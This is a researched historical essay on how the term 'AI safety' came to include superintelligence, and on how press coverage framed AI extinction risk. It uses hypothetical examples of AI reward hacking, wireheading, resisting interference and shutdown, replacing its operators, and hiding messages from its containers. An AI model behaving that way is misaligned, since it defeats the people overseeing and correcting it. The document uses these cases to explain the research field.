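# How "AI safety" came to cover superintelligence, and how the threat to humanity became a headline

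## What the terms mean and what the dispute is about

AI safety is work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People disagree about which harms the term covers. Some use it for any harm, from a biased hiring program to a self-driving car crash. Others mean mainly catastrophe, above all human extinction.

Examples show how much these uses differ. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) imagines an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded only for finishing its task. If a vase is in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because that is quicker and doesn't reduce the reward. The designers can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody is likely to think of everything in advance. A safe robot, in this sense, cleans the office without damaging things.

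*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets a very different standard for safety. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work, and it calls such a machine safe if the chance that releasing it kills more than a billion people is at most 50%. A machine that breaks vases can still meet this standard. The post takes the standard from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on superintelligent machines, who thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in making it less than certain that everyone dies.

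### The dangers and the people who study them

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the subject, quotes the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A system that outdid the best chemists, lawyers and generals at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

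An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. This definition follows Bostrom (2009), who included disasters that people survive but that permanently limit what humanity could become. An earthquake that kills a million people is not existential, because humanity recovers from it. Bostrom's best-known example of an existential disaster is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine turns the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory and stops anyone from interfering, because interference would mean fewer paperclips.

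The paperclip machine goes wrong in the same way as the cleaning robot. It pursues the goal it was given, which leaves out nearly everything people care about. Researchers use the term AI alignment for the general problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that its makers or humanity intend. Some who work on the extreme cases prefer the narrower term existential safety, which covers only preventing an existential catastrophe.

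Present harms are those that AI already causes, for example when a company's software rejects qualified applicants because of their sex, or a chatbot reveals personal details from its training text. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, list algorithmic bias, misinformation, loss of privacy and the use of artists' work without consent among the concerns of the research community known as FAccT, for fairness, accountability and transparency. Its field is commonly called AI ethics. In a typical study, researchers might measure whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with dark skin than with light, and ask who is responsible for the mistakes.

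These groups of dangers overlap more than their names suggest. Terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence. Dangers that are not yet present are also not necessarily distant. Researchers used to speak of short-term and long-term safety, and *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of Britain's AI Security Institute, objects that those labels assumed existential risk was far off. Its author thinks that risk may be only a few years away.

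### A fear older than its name

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler sent a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler asked what sort of creature would succeed man as master of the earth, and answered that people were building it. He reasoned that machines would need people to feed and repair them, and so would keep humans much as humans keep horses and dogs, probably in greater comfort than before. He nonetheless called for "war to the death" against every machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, lists the letter as the first case of machine intelligence as an existential risk. The letter fits only the second half of Bostrom's definition, since Butler's humans live on in captivity. Extermination came later, in Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots kill all but one human.

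After computers arrived, mathematicians took up an idea that had belonged to satire and theatre. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would at some stage take control. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, discussed Butler by name in a paper in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He complained that the public dismissed Butler's prediction because they assumed a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it. Checkers programs were already a counterexample. They adjusted their play by studying the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of this they could beat their programmers.

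Wiener drew two dangers from the example. A machine may act so fast that its owners learn too late that they should have switched it off, and it may follow an instruction literally when the instruction poorly states what they wanted. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that has learned war from war games can win on points while ruining its own country. Wiener wrote that people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". His article presents the two examples within a page of each other, as results of the same fault. This is probably the best argument for letting one word cover both the vase and the end of humanity. The obvious reply is that humanity, unlike a bankrupt bottle-maker, could not learn the lesson and start again.

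The step to superintelligence came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human minds far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

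Good did not mean this as a warning, since the paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually drop that sentence and the condition about docility. The condition mattered to Good, who had written in 1959 that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines were made to behave. By 1970, as Muehlhauser records, Good was proposing an association to study the safeguards and explaining that cutting the power might not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, Good wrote that "survival" in the paper's first sentence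 should perhaps read "extinction", because competition between nations would keep anyone from stopping the machines.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of the possible "physical extinction of the human race" in 1993. The idea still had little standing among scientists. Burden et al. recount that the astronomer Martin Rees, who took other threats to civilisation seriously, placed Vinge at or beyond "the visionary fringe". Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gathered the arguments in 2014 and got them into the newspapers. According to the recollection in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the people who worried about extinction adopted the phrase "AI safety" only around 2015, about a century and a half after Butler's letter. These dates show that the companies now selling AI did not invent the fear of it, but not whether they have since found a use for it.

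### Agenda-setting and framing

Much of the quarrel concerns what news coverage does to people, and students of the media separate two effects that everyday talk runs together.

Agenda-setting is the influence of the news on which issues people and politicians think important. In the founding study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw (1972) interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also sorted the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that supplied most of the town's political news. The issues covered most prominently were the ones voters named most often, with a correlation of .967, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities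 matched the news as a whole better than the news about the party they leaned towards, so they were not simply picking out what their own side said. McCombs and Shaw noted that correlations do not prove the effect. Editors and voters may both have been responding to the Vietnam War.

Framing is how the news presents an issue once it is covering it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more prominent, to promote a particular account of what the problem is, what causes it, who is to blame and what to do. For decades American news put foreign civil wars in a cold war frame, which presented the war as the problem, communist rebels as its cause, the rebels as godless aggressors, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

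Entman also describes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on the effect of wording alone. They told people that a disease would kill 600 and asked them to choose between programmes to fight it. They described the cautious programme to one group as saving 200 people, and 72% chose it. They told another group that 400 people would die under the same programme, and 22% chose it.

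In *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming*, Scheufele and Tewksbury (2007) argue that agenda-setting affects whether people think about an issue, while framing affects how they think about it. Agenda-setting works through memory, because an issue comes to mind more easily when people have encountered it often. Framing works by persuading people that one idea bears on another, for instance that a tax should be judged by its effect on unemployment. They suggest that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, but that framing probably requires readers to pay attention. McCombs himself, however, came to regard framing as a refined kind of agenda-setting.

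In the case of AI, a month of front-page stories puts the subject on the agenda, whatever the stories say. If they present AI mainly as a threat to the survival of humanity, that is extinction framing. A story about the same technology could instead begin with a program refusing a woman a loan, blame the bank and propose an audit as the remedy. Those who complain that extinction crowds out other concerns may therefore mean that there are too few stories about present harms, or that stories about AI leave those harms out. The first claim can be checked by counting stories, but the second takes close reading. Neither method shows what readers made of the stories, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it has influenced the audience.

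### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI safety and extinction tend to mix three questions: whether the danger is real, whether "safety" is the right word for it, and whether the danger has received more attention than it deserves. Answering one does little to answer the others.

Whether the danger is real depends on whether anyone can build a superintelligence, how soon, and whether its makers could control it. A person's view of the danger doesn't determine whether they accept the word "safety". Someone who thinks extinction from AI is quite likely may still dislike the word because it makes the end of humanity sound like an ordinary product hazard, while someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may accept it because engineers who guard against rare accidents also do safety work.

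The dispute over the term "AI safety" is partly about its definition. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) borrows a distinction from debates about justice between a concept, which nearly everyone shares because it is vague, and a conception, which is one group's detailed reading of it. Nearly everyone wants AI to be safe, but people disagree about what that requires. The history of the term doesn't settle the disagreement in either side's favor. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the engineers' traditional meaning of safety, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, and find that existential risk and social injustice are both later extensions of it.

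To judge whether extinction has had too much attention, we need to know how much it has had and decide how much it deserves. One standard is to give each danger attention in proportion to its likelihood multiplied by its size, in which case even a small chance of extinction deserves a great deal. Another is to put people who are already suffering first. People who hold different standards could agree on every figure about news coverage and still disagree about whether it was excessive. Attention also comes from newspapers, the public, governments, funders and scientific journals, and a danger can dominate one of these while hardly appearing in another.

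The meaning of "AI safety" and the attention given to different risks affect each other, which is why the quarrel over the label has been so bitter. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the boundaries of a field shape who counts as an expert in it and who joins the political conversation. Entman, following the sociologist William Gamson, adds that a frame becomes very powerful once an accepted term conveys it, because anyone who uses a different term risks not being understood. If "AI safety" comes to mean the prevention of extinction, a specialist in biased hiring software may find that a government meeting on AI safety leaves that subject out.

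The main positions in the dispute answer different questions among the three, so a person can hold more than one of them:

- Extinction is the gravest harm that AI could do, so it belongs under safety and deserved its headlines.
- Talk of extinction draws attention away from the people whom AI is harming now, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis.
- "Safety" is a pretext for control, whether by officials who want to police what machines may say or by large firms that want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford, which would be a case of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.
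- The term should cover every harm from AI, with bias and extinction as parts of one field.
- Extinction needs a name of its own, such as existential safety, because a word that also covers self-driving cars and rude chatbots no longer tells anyone what is at stake.

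## How research on superintelligence came to be called AI safety

The people who first tried to work out how to make a superintelligence harmless called this work "Friendly AI" until 2014.

It came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with partners in 2000. Yudkowsky used "singularity" to mean the intelligence explosion that Good had described. In April 2001 the Singularity Institute announced a long text on Friendly AI to "the academic and futurist communities" and asked for comments. The finished version, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), describes the goals and mental design that a machine would need in order to be benevolent. *What is Friendly AI?*, a short introduction from May 2001, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are on the whole good for humanity, and gives the machines in *The Matrix* and *Terminator*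 as examples of "unFriendly" AI.

"Friendly", with a capital F, was a technical term for an AI that had benevolent goals and kept them while it rewrote itself to become much more intelligent. The contents list of the April text includes wireheading, the problem of a machine that gets its reward directly instead of doing the work the reward was for. Yudkowsky's summary also uses the word "safe", but only as one of several descriptions of what an AI might turn out to be, along with "benevolent" and "helpful", and not yet as the name of a subject.

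### Whether Yampolskiy coined the phrase

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed a different name in 2011 in *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*. He attacked machine ethics, the study of how to give machines moral judgement, and wanted a science of safety engineering instead. He challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even while improving their own intelligence.

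Yampolskiy expanded the argument with Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper criticizes most papers on machine ethics for merely debating which human school of ethics to install, and for considering only machines of roughly human intelligence or below. A superintelligence would not fear punishment or need anything people could offer, so the usual reasons for behaving well would not apply.

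One of Yampolskiy and Fox's examples is a superintelligence that its makers have locked in a sealed computer. A scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to test, and asks the machine only which to try first. The answer takes a bit or two of information, which leaves the machine little room to hide a message, and bad advice would delay a cure by three years at most. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted "AI safety engineers" to vet such questions in advance. They called the whole enterprise "a new field which we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'", and it focused mainly on superintelligence from the start.

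In UofL News' *Q&A* (2024), the university also credits Yampolskiy with coining the shorter phrase, "AI safety", in a 2011 publication. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term “AI safety”* (2025) repeats the claim and identifies the publication as the paper against machine ethics, which he presented at a conference in Thessaloniki.

The claim is hard to prove, and his own work gives some reason to doubt it. Yampolskiy and Fox say that work in the area had already begun, and cite papers from 1998, 2003 and 2006. They also describe confining a superintelligence, an idea they trace to the engineer Eric Drexler in 1986, as a common theme in "AI safety research", without explaining the phrase. In 1994 two computer scientists had asked their colleagues to find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not harm a human. None of these is an earlier use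 of the exact phrase. But both words are ordinary, so anyone discussing whether an AI was safe might have put them together, and the university offers no evidence that nobody had.

By 2014 the phrase was in common use. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute that Yudkowsky had founded, wrote in a post that year that safety researchers regularly talked of "AI safety", "software system safety" and "safe reinforcement learning" without upsetting other AI researchers. He treated these as everyday expressions and named no inventor. "AI safety" could have spread that far in three years, but it could equally have arisen in several places. Yampolskiy has a better claim to having put safety engineering into a title as a rival to ethics and argued for it.

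Yampolskiy, whom Louisville credits with naming AI safety, also gave the engineers' word "safety" a stricter meaning. Engineers settle for acceptable risk and, as Fearnley and Habli point out, rarely expect to remove a risk altogether. In an interview for MIRI, *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, he sounded like an engineer when he compared AI to product design, where the only concern is product liability. His example was a military drone that finds targets but leaves the decision to fire to a person. But when Muehlhauser asked about fully autonomous machines, the kind that worry Yampolskiy most, he answered that they could never be safe and that nobody should build them. He thought someone might at best show that such a machine would probably keep to fixed limits, which he considered far short of safety.

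### Choosing a name for its audience

The Singularity Institute had meanwhile become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. It had sold its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation that taught people about new technology, and had agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. MIRI (2013) reported that researchers in its market research said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and advised something very general, like the Santa Fe Institute or the Stanford AI Laboratory. MIRI called the new name's vagueness "a feature, not a bug", and said its mission of making smarter-than-human intelligence benefit society had not changed.

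One supporter, in a forum post titled *The Singularity Wars*, also welcomed the change because it dropped the phrase "artificial intelligence". The phrase had been an embarrassment in the software industry since the early 1990s, when the field failed to live up to its promises and lost much of its funding. The supporter had worked at a software company where nobody used it even in private, though the founder had a doctorate in computer science. By switching to "machine intelligence", the institute had got rid of "two taboo words at once". The supporter conceded that the new name might be too broad, since it would suit any AI research group, including one rushing to build the kind of AI that MIRI feared.

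That settled the institute's name, but its subject was still called Friendly AI. In his 2014 post, Muehlhauser considered the possible replacements one by one, and nearly all his objections were about what people might think when they heard the name.

"Friendly AI" was the most established term, but it sounded too whimsical for serious research and could make people think MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot in *Star Wars*. "Safe AGI" and "AGI safety" were easier to understand. Muehlhauser added that people like being safe, and that governments like saying they fund work to keep the public safe. A friend had warned him that AI researchers might take offence at the term, as an accusation that their own machines were unsafe, but he had never met that reaction. He was more afraid that they would laugh, because they might think it impossible to make a machine safe if it was cleverer than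 any human and could act anywhere in the world.

"High-assurance AGI" came from computer science, where engineers build high-assurance systems, such as autopilots, to unusually strong guarantees because lives depend on them. Muehlhauser thought this was a good analogy for MIRI's work, but that nobody would believe the term because it sounded like "Totally safe all-powerful demon lord". "Control", the word Bostrom had used in *Superintelligence*, was more believable because people would picture a machine under lock and key. Muehlhauser doubted that locking the machine up would work in the end, but he thought it would be all right if people learned that later. He worried that if MIRI used "control", someone would accuse it of wanting to enslave conscious robots.

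He thought "Ethical AGI" was the worst option. It sounded philosophical, and many people regard philosophy as confused and unproductive. It also seemed to imply that there are objective moral facts, and it suggested that most of the work was choosing the machine's goals, which he thought was false. "Beneficial AGI" was better, but it might still call to mind a group of cranks writing about how machines must be nice, without any mathematics. He settled on "AGI safety", the term he disliked least.

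One reader objected that the names didn't mean the same thing, an issue Muehlhauser had mostly passed over. A safe machine need not be a Friendly one, the reader wrote, because "safe" usually means keeping change to a minimum. The institute had hoped that a Friendly AI would wipe out diseases and prevent nuclear war, and a machine that sat in a locked room doing nothing would be safe but wouldn't help with either.

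Muehlhauser's post is good evidence that people worried about superintelligence knew the advantages of the word "safety" and said so publicly. There is nothing sinister in this, since any organisation that wants money and recruits thinks about how its name sounds. The post is weaker evidence that they meant to widen the subject, because the term he chose, "AGI safety", leaves out cleaning robots and self-driving cars.

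### Value alignment

MIRI soon settled on "alignment", a word missing from Muehlhauser's list. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, wrote in an online discussion that his field should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". He argued, partly on mathematical grounds, that a machine maximising a quantity that depends on only a few features of the world will often push the other features to extreme values if that helps even slightly. People may care about one of those other features. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

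Russell added that designers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent machines that work among people. Russell, a leading researcher, was thus backing Wiener's earlier idea that small and large disasters have the same cause. He also made the problem part of ordinary AI research, just as he considered containment part of nuclear fusion research.

MIRI took up the word quickly. Drafts of its research plan still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. It is less clear who deserves credit for the term. A member of MIRI's staff remembered that Russell had suggested it to them, but when asked at a public event years later, Russell said that he had not coined it. Two researchers had published a paper on value alignment in 2002, but hardly anyone cited it. Russell did not stay with the word. Quanta Magazine's *Concerns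 of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) reports that an open letter he drafted in January 2015 called for AI that was "robust and beneficial". He later preferred "the problem of control".

"Alignment" has the advantage of being a narrower term than "safety", since it concerns only a machine's goals. A machine that nobody has aligned might still be safe if its makers could keep it locked up, and an aligned machine might be dangerous because it made careless mistakes or because its owner wanted something dreadful. People who use "alignment" to mean preventing extinction are assuming that aligning machines would be enough to prevent it.

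### Accidents in machine learning

"AI safety" nevertheless became the common label. The charitable funder Open Philanthropy already writes of "a funder concerned about AI safety", as though the phrase needs no explanation, in its notes of a conversation about existential risk, *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015). Most AI researchers, however, did not want to discuss the end of humanity. In *Transcript: Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Conn (2016) recalls watching four White House symposia on AI at which speakers insisted on keeping to short-term issues. When they described their own research, it often concerned control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced machines.

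Dario Amodei, who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Chris Olah and four others while at Google, told Conn how the paper came about. He had worked on speech recognition and had seen systems that were nearly as good as a person on clean recordings of American speakers but terrible on accented speech. Researchers had studied such failures, but they were scattered and often did not know of each other. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking. He wanted a "middle space" between these two kinds of work, where people could think about how machine learning goes wrong in systems they were building or soon would build.

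The paper duly changed the subject. Amodei and colleagues note that public discussion often uses "AI safety" for the prevention of accidents, and they define an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They then sort accidents by where the mistake lies. Machine learning systems work towards an objective, a formula that scores how well they are doing. The designer may have written down the wrong formula. Or the designer may know what is wanted but be unable to check it often enough. Or the formula may be right, but the system has not yet learned enough to act on it without doing damage. This gives five research problems, each of which they illustrate with the office-cleaning robot:

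- Avoiding negative side effects. This is the problem of the vase, and of everything else that the designers might forget to protect.
- Avoiding reward hacking. A robot that earns its reward when it sees no mess might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.
- Scalable oversight. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep a stray phone, but it can't ask the office staff about every object it finds.
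- Safe exploration. It may try out different ways of mopping, but must not find out what happens when it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift. Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

These problems are harder than they look, as the first one shows. An obvious way to prevent side effects is to penalise the robot for any change to the room, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still, but standing still is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They could also penalise the robot for having the power to affect things. One standard measure of that power counts the choices open to a machine but ignores how much each one matters, so a button that cuts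 off electricity to a million homes counts for almost nothing. A robot with this penalty might even break the vase on purpose so that it no longer had the option of breaking it later.

Amodei and colleagues mention superintelligence mainly to set it aside. They write that a useful discussion of accidents doesn't require extreme scenarios, which can make it speculative and imprecise. They place MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford in a "futurist community" whose work they call more philosophical than their own. But they acknowledge that MIRI had already studied some of their problems, including wireheading, and they present reward hacking as a more general form of wireheading. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI text had listed wireheading in its contents fifteen years before the Google paper, which used a cleaning robot to explain reward hacking.

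In Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) likewise wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that researchers should ground their concerns in real machine learning. Olah described the five problems as long-term questions, "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems. The robot stood for a more powerful system, but the announcement did not specify how powerful.

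The new definition was also narrower than it looked. It covered unintended failures of any size but not deliberate misuse, and Amodei and colleagues listed privacy and fairness separately, as related problems on which they supported other people's work. Amodei himself did not always separate fairness from accidents. When Conn's co-host asked how he had become interested in safety, he mentioned, among other failures, that Google's photo software had unintentionally labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. If the paper had explicitly counted such errors as safety problems, the later quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics might have been milder, though people who study discrimination would probably still have objected to treating it as an engineering fault.

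### Was the broad name a tactic?

In his 2026 post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger writes that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their subject legitimate, by broadening it to cover such things as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. His example is *Concrete Problems*, which thanks him for detailed comments on a draft. He presents this account as his own view and cites no letters or minutes from the time.

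The best support comes from the people who wrote the paper. Several of them later worked at the AI company Anthropic, which released a conversation among its founders. One of them, evidently Olah, remembers the paper as "almost a kind of political project". Many people at the time did not take safety seriously. The speaker says the aim was to collect problems that researchers would agree were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at different institutions. To build support for publication, the speaker talked to 20 researchers at Google's AI laboratory, Google Brain. The speaker now thinks that the list did not hold up well and that these were not really the right problems, but that the paper mattered as "a consensus-building exercise".

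This is also a memory from years afterwards, but it is a participant's and does the speaker no particular credit. Records from the period show that Amodei and his co-authors were close to people who worried about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* says that Amodei and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt went with the funder's Holden Karnofsky to meet MIRI in 2013 and discuss its strategy. When Karnofsky recommended the paper by Amodei and colleagues in June 2016, he described four of its authors as friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. He also said that the paper showed the sort of research he would be most excited to fund to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Karnofsky's case for funding the cause, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, refers to "accident risks",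 and the paper also uses the word "accident".

Still, the paper openly cites Bostrom in its introduction, names MIRI, and thanks several people known for their concern about extinction. Amodei also had a reason for the broad approach that was unrelated to respectability. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), a summary of an interview about the risk from superintelligence, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve today's problems and can be done like any other machine learning research. Someone who believes that would write about present-day systems even if everybody already took the risk of extinction seriously, because those are the systems available for experiments.

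Krueger is probably right that respectability was one motive, and the founders' conversation makes that hard to deny. His claim that the term was "adopted around 2015" is less certain. It suggests that a group decided on the term around then, but Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser were both using it earlier, and Amodei and colleagues treated it as a phrase that the public already used. The confusion over who first said "alignment" also shows how unreliable such memories are. It seems more likely that the phrase was already in use, that people who feared extinction noticed its advantages, and that *Concrete Problems* then gave it a meaning that other researchers could accept.

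They accepted it, with consequences that the people who feared extinction had not wanted. Two of the people who wrote the paper helped to write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which divides the subject into four parts. "Alignment" is only one of them, and the others include making systems withstand unusual conditions and noticing when something is going wrong. In his doctoral thesis of the same year, Krueger observed that "AI alignment" was overtaking "AI safety" as the name for technical work against existential risk, because it was more specific. He later became a research director at Britain's AI Security Institute. The other research director, Yarin Gal, was happy to be called an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" researcher, a name that others had promoted because "safety" had become so broad.

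By 2026, "alignment" and "safety" had swapped associations. A researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

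## How superintelligence became headline news

Most people first heard in 2014 that a superintelligence might end humanity. The warning came from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the car maker Elon Musk, neither of whom worked on AI. The subject returned to the news in 2023 and again in 2025 and 2026. Each time, the people giving the warning were more closely involved in developing AI and called for more drastic action.

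### Hawking, Musk and a conference in Puerto Rico

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. That December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could "spell the end of the human race". In a short version of Good's intelligence explosion argument, he said that a machine in charge of its own development "would take off on its own" and that humans, who evolve slowly, couldn't compete. Earlier that year Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", and The Conversation set his remark beside Hawking's. By the end of the year, according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the two men's comments and Bostrom's book had "the media buzzing".

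The same article reported a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists. They strongly expected someone to build, within the century, a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, though they thought it very hard to say when. So experts took part of the premise seriously, even if few were talking to newspapers about extinction.

In the first days of January 2015, about 70 researchers met at a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss the future of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a new charity that aimed to reduce existential risks, organised the meeting with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. The organisers kept journalists out so that people could speak freely. On 11 January the institute published an open letter.

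CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) described the first signatories as "AI scientists and AI safety researchers", and named Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser as examples of the second group. So at Cambridge, an "AI safety researcher" already meant someone who worried about superintelligence, about a year and a half before the Google paper on the cleaning robot. Hawking and Musk, both advisers to CSER, also signed.

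People with very different opinions soon signed. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI; all three founders of the AI company DeepMind; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; and Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI. The text had to be mild because Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had circulated it to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided news stories about it were damaging the field's reputation.

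### One letter and its headlines

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is very mild. It begins with AI's progress in speech recognition, driverless cars and translation, and suggests that AI might one day help eradicate disease and poverty. The signatories recommend "expanded research" to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter's most negative phrase is "potential pitfalls", and it does not contain the words "superintelligence", "extinction", "danger" or "safety".

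These are some of the headlines under which people read about it:

- The institute's own announcement, by Galef (2015), was *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*.
- A news agency story carried the headline *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).
- The story on the BBC's website was the BBC's *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*.
- The technology site CNET ran a story by Statt (2015), *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*.
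- An Irish technology site illustrated its story with a picture of the Terminator. This was Silicon Republic's *Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking sign deal* (2015), and the rest of the headline was "to keep AI from ending humanity".

The BBC's headline reversed the letter's meaning, since the signatories had asked for more research and had not pledged to rein in any. The story itself was much better. It mentioned the hopes of ending disease and poverty, gave unemployment as a short-term concern, and quoted the letter accurately. But it ended with Hawking's interview from the month before, so readers who finished it were left with a warning that the human race was in peril. CNET's story was less faithful to the letter. Statt opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", which he placed decades away, and wrongly described the letter as a pledge to coordinate progress so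 that AI would not grow beyond human control.

In Entman's terms, the headlines changed the frame. The signatories were concerned about a shortage of research on making AI useful and reliable, and they called for more of it. The headlines presented the machines themselves as the problem and restraining them as the remedy.

In Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the technology journalist Erik Sofge called the BBC's headline a "falsehood" and told readers that many journalists were lying to them. He pointed out that the BBC and CNET had quoted Hawking and Musk, whom he called "the collective voice of AI panic", instead of anyone who had helped write the letter. He attributed this mostly to time pressure. A reporter in a hurry can copy some sentences from a document, add an old remark by a famous genius, and publish within the hour,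 while interviewing a specialist takes longer and tends to weaken the story.

Sofge did interview two people involved. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had been in San Juan and contributed to the letter, said its purpose was partly to calm the public. He was concerned about programs that reach a goal in a way nobody expected, such as a mortgage company's software that might dig so deep into an applicant's data that it broke privacy law. He complained that "the popular press in particular" preferred the extreme angle of AI taking over, which was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought a few people should study superintelligence, much as a few physicists calculate the effects of unlikely cosmic disasters.

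Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She said the institute had wanted to show AI researchers as "responsible people" who were trying to build beneficial machines. Sofge thought the press had punished the institute for being broad-minded enough to mention runaway AI at all.

Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and Sofge had to add a correction. He wrote that he had underplayed the institute's interest in "taking immediate action related to superintelligence", or perhaps had underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is". In the video announcing the gift, Musk spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. *Artificial intelligence research call*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, quotes him as saying he signed the letter because "AI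 safety is important".

Sofge was right about the headlines but wrong about the motives behind the letter. Selman's "us" may have included most of the signatories, but it did not include the charity that had organised the letter, whose stated purpose was to reduce existential risks, or the man who was about to pay for the research. Reporters could also have written an accurate story about extinction using better evidence from the twelve-page document on possible research that the institute had attached to the letter. The document deals with self-driving cars, privacy, lost jobs and autonomous weapons, and near the end it quotes Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, on the possibility that people could one day lose control of superintelligences.

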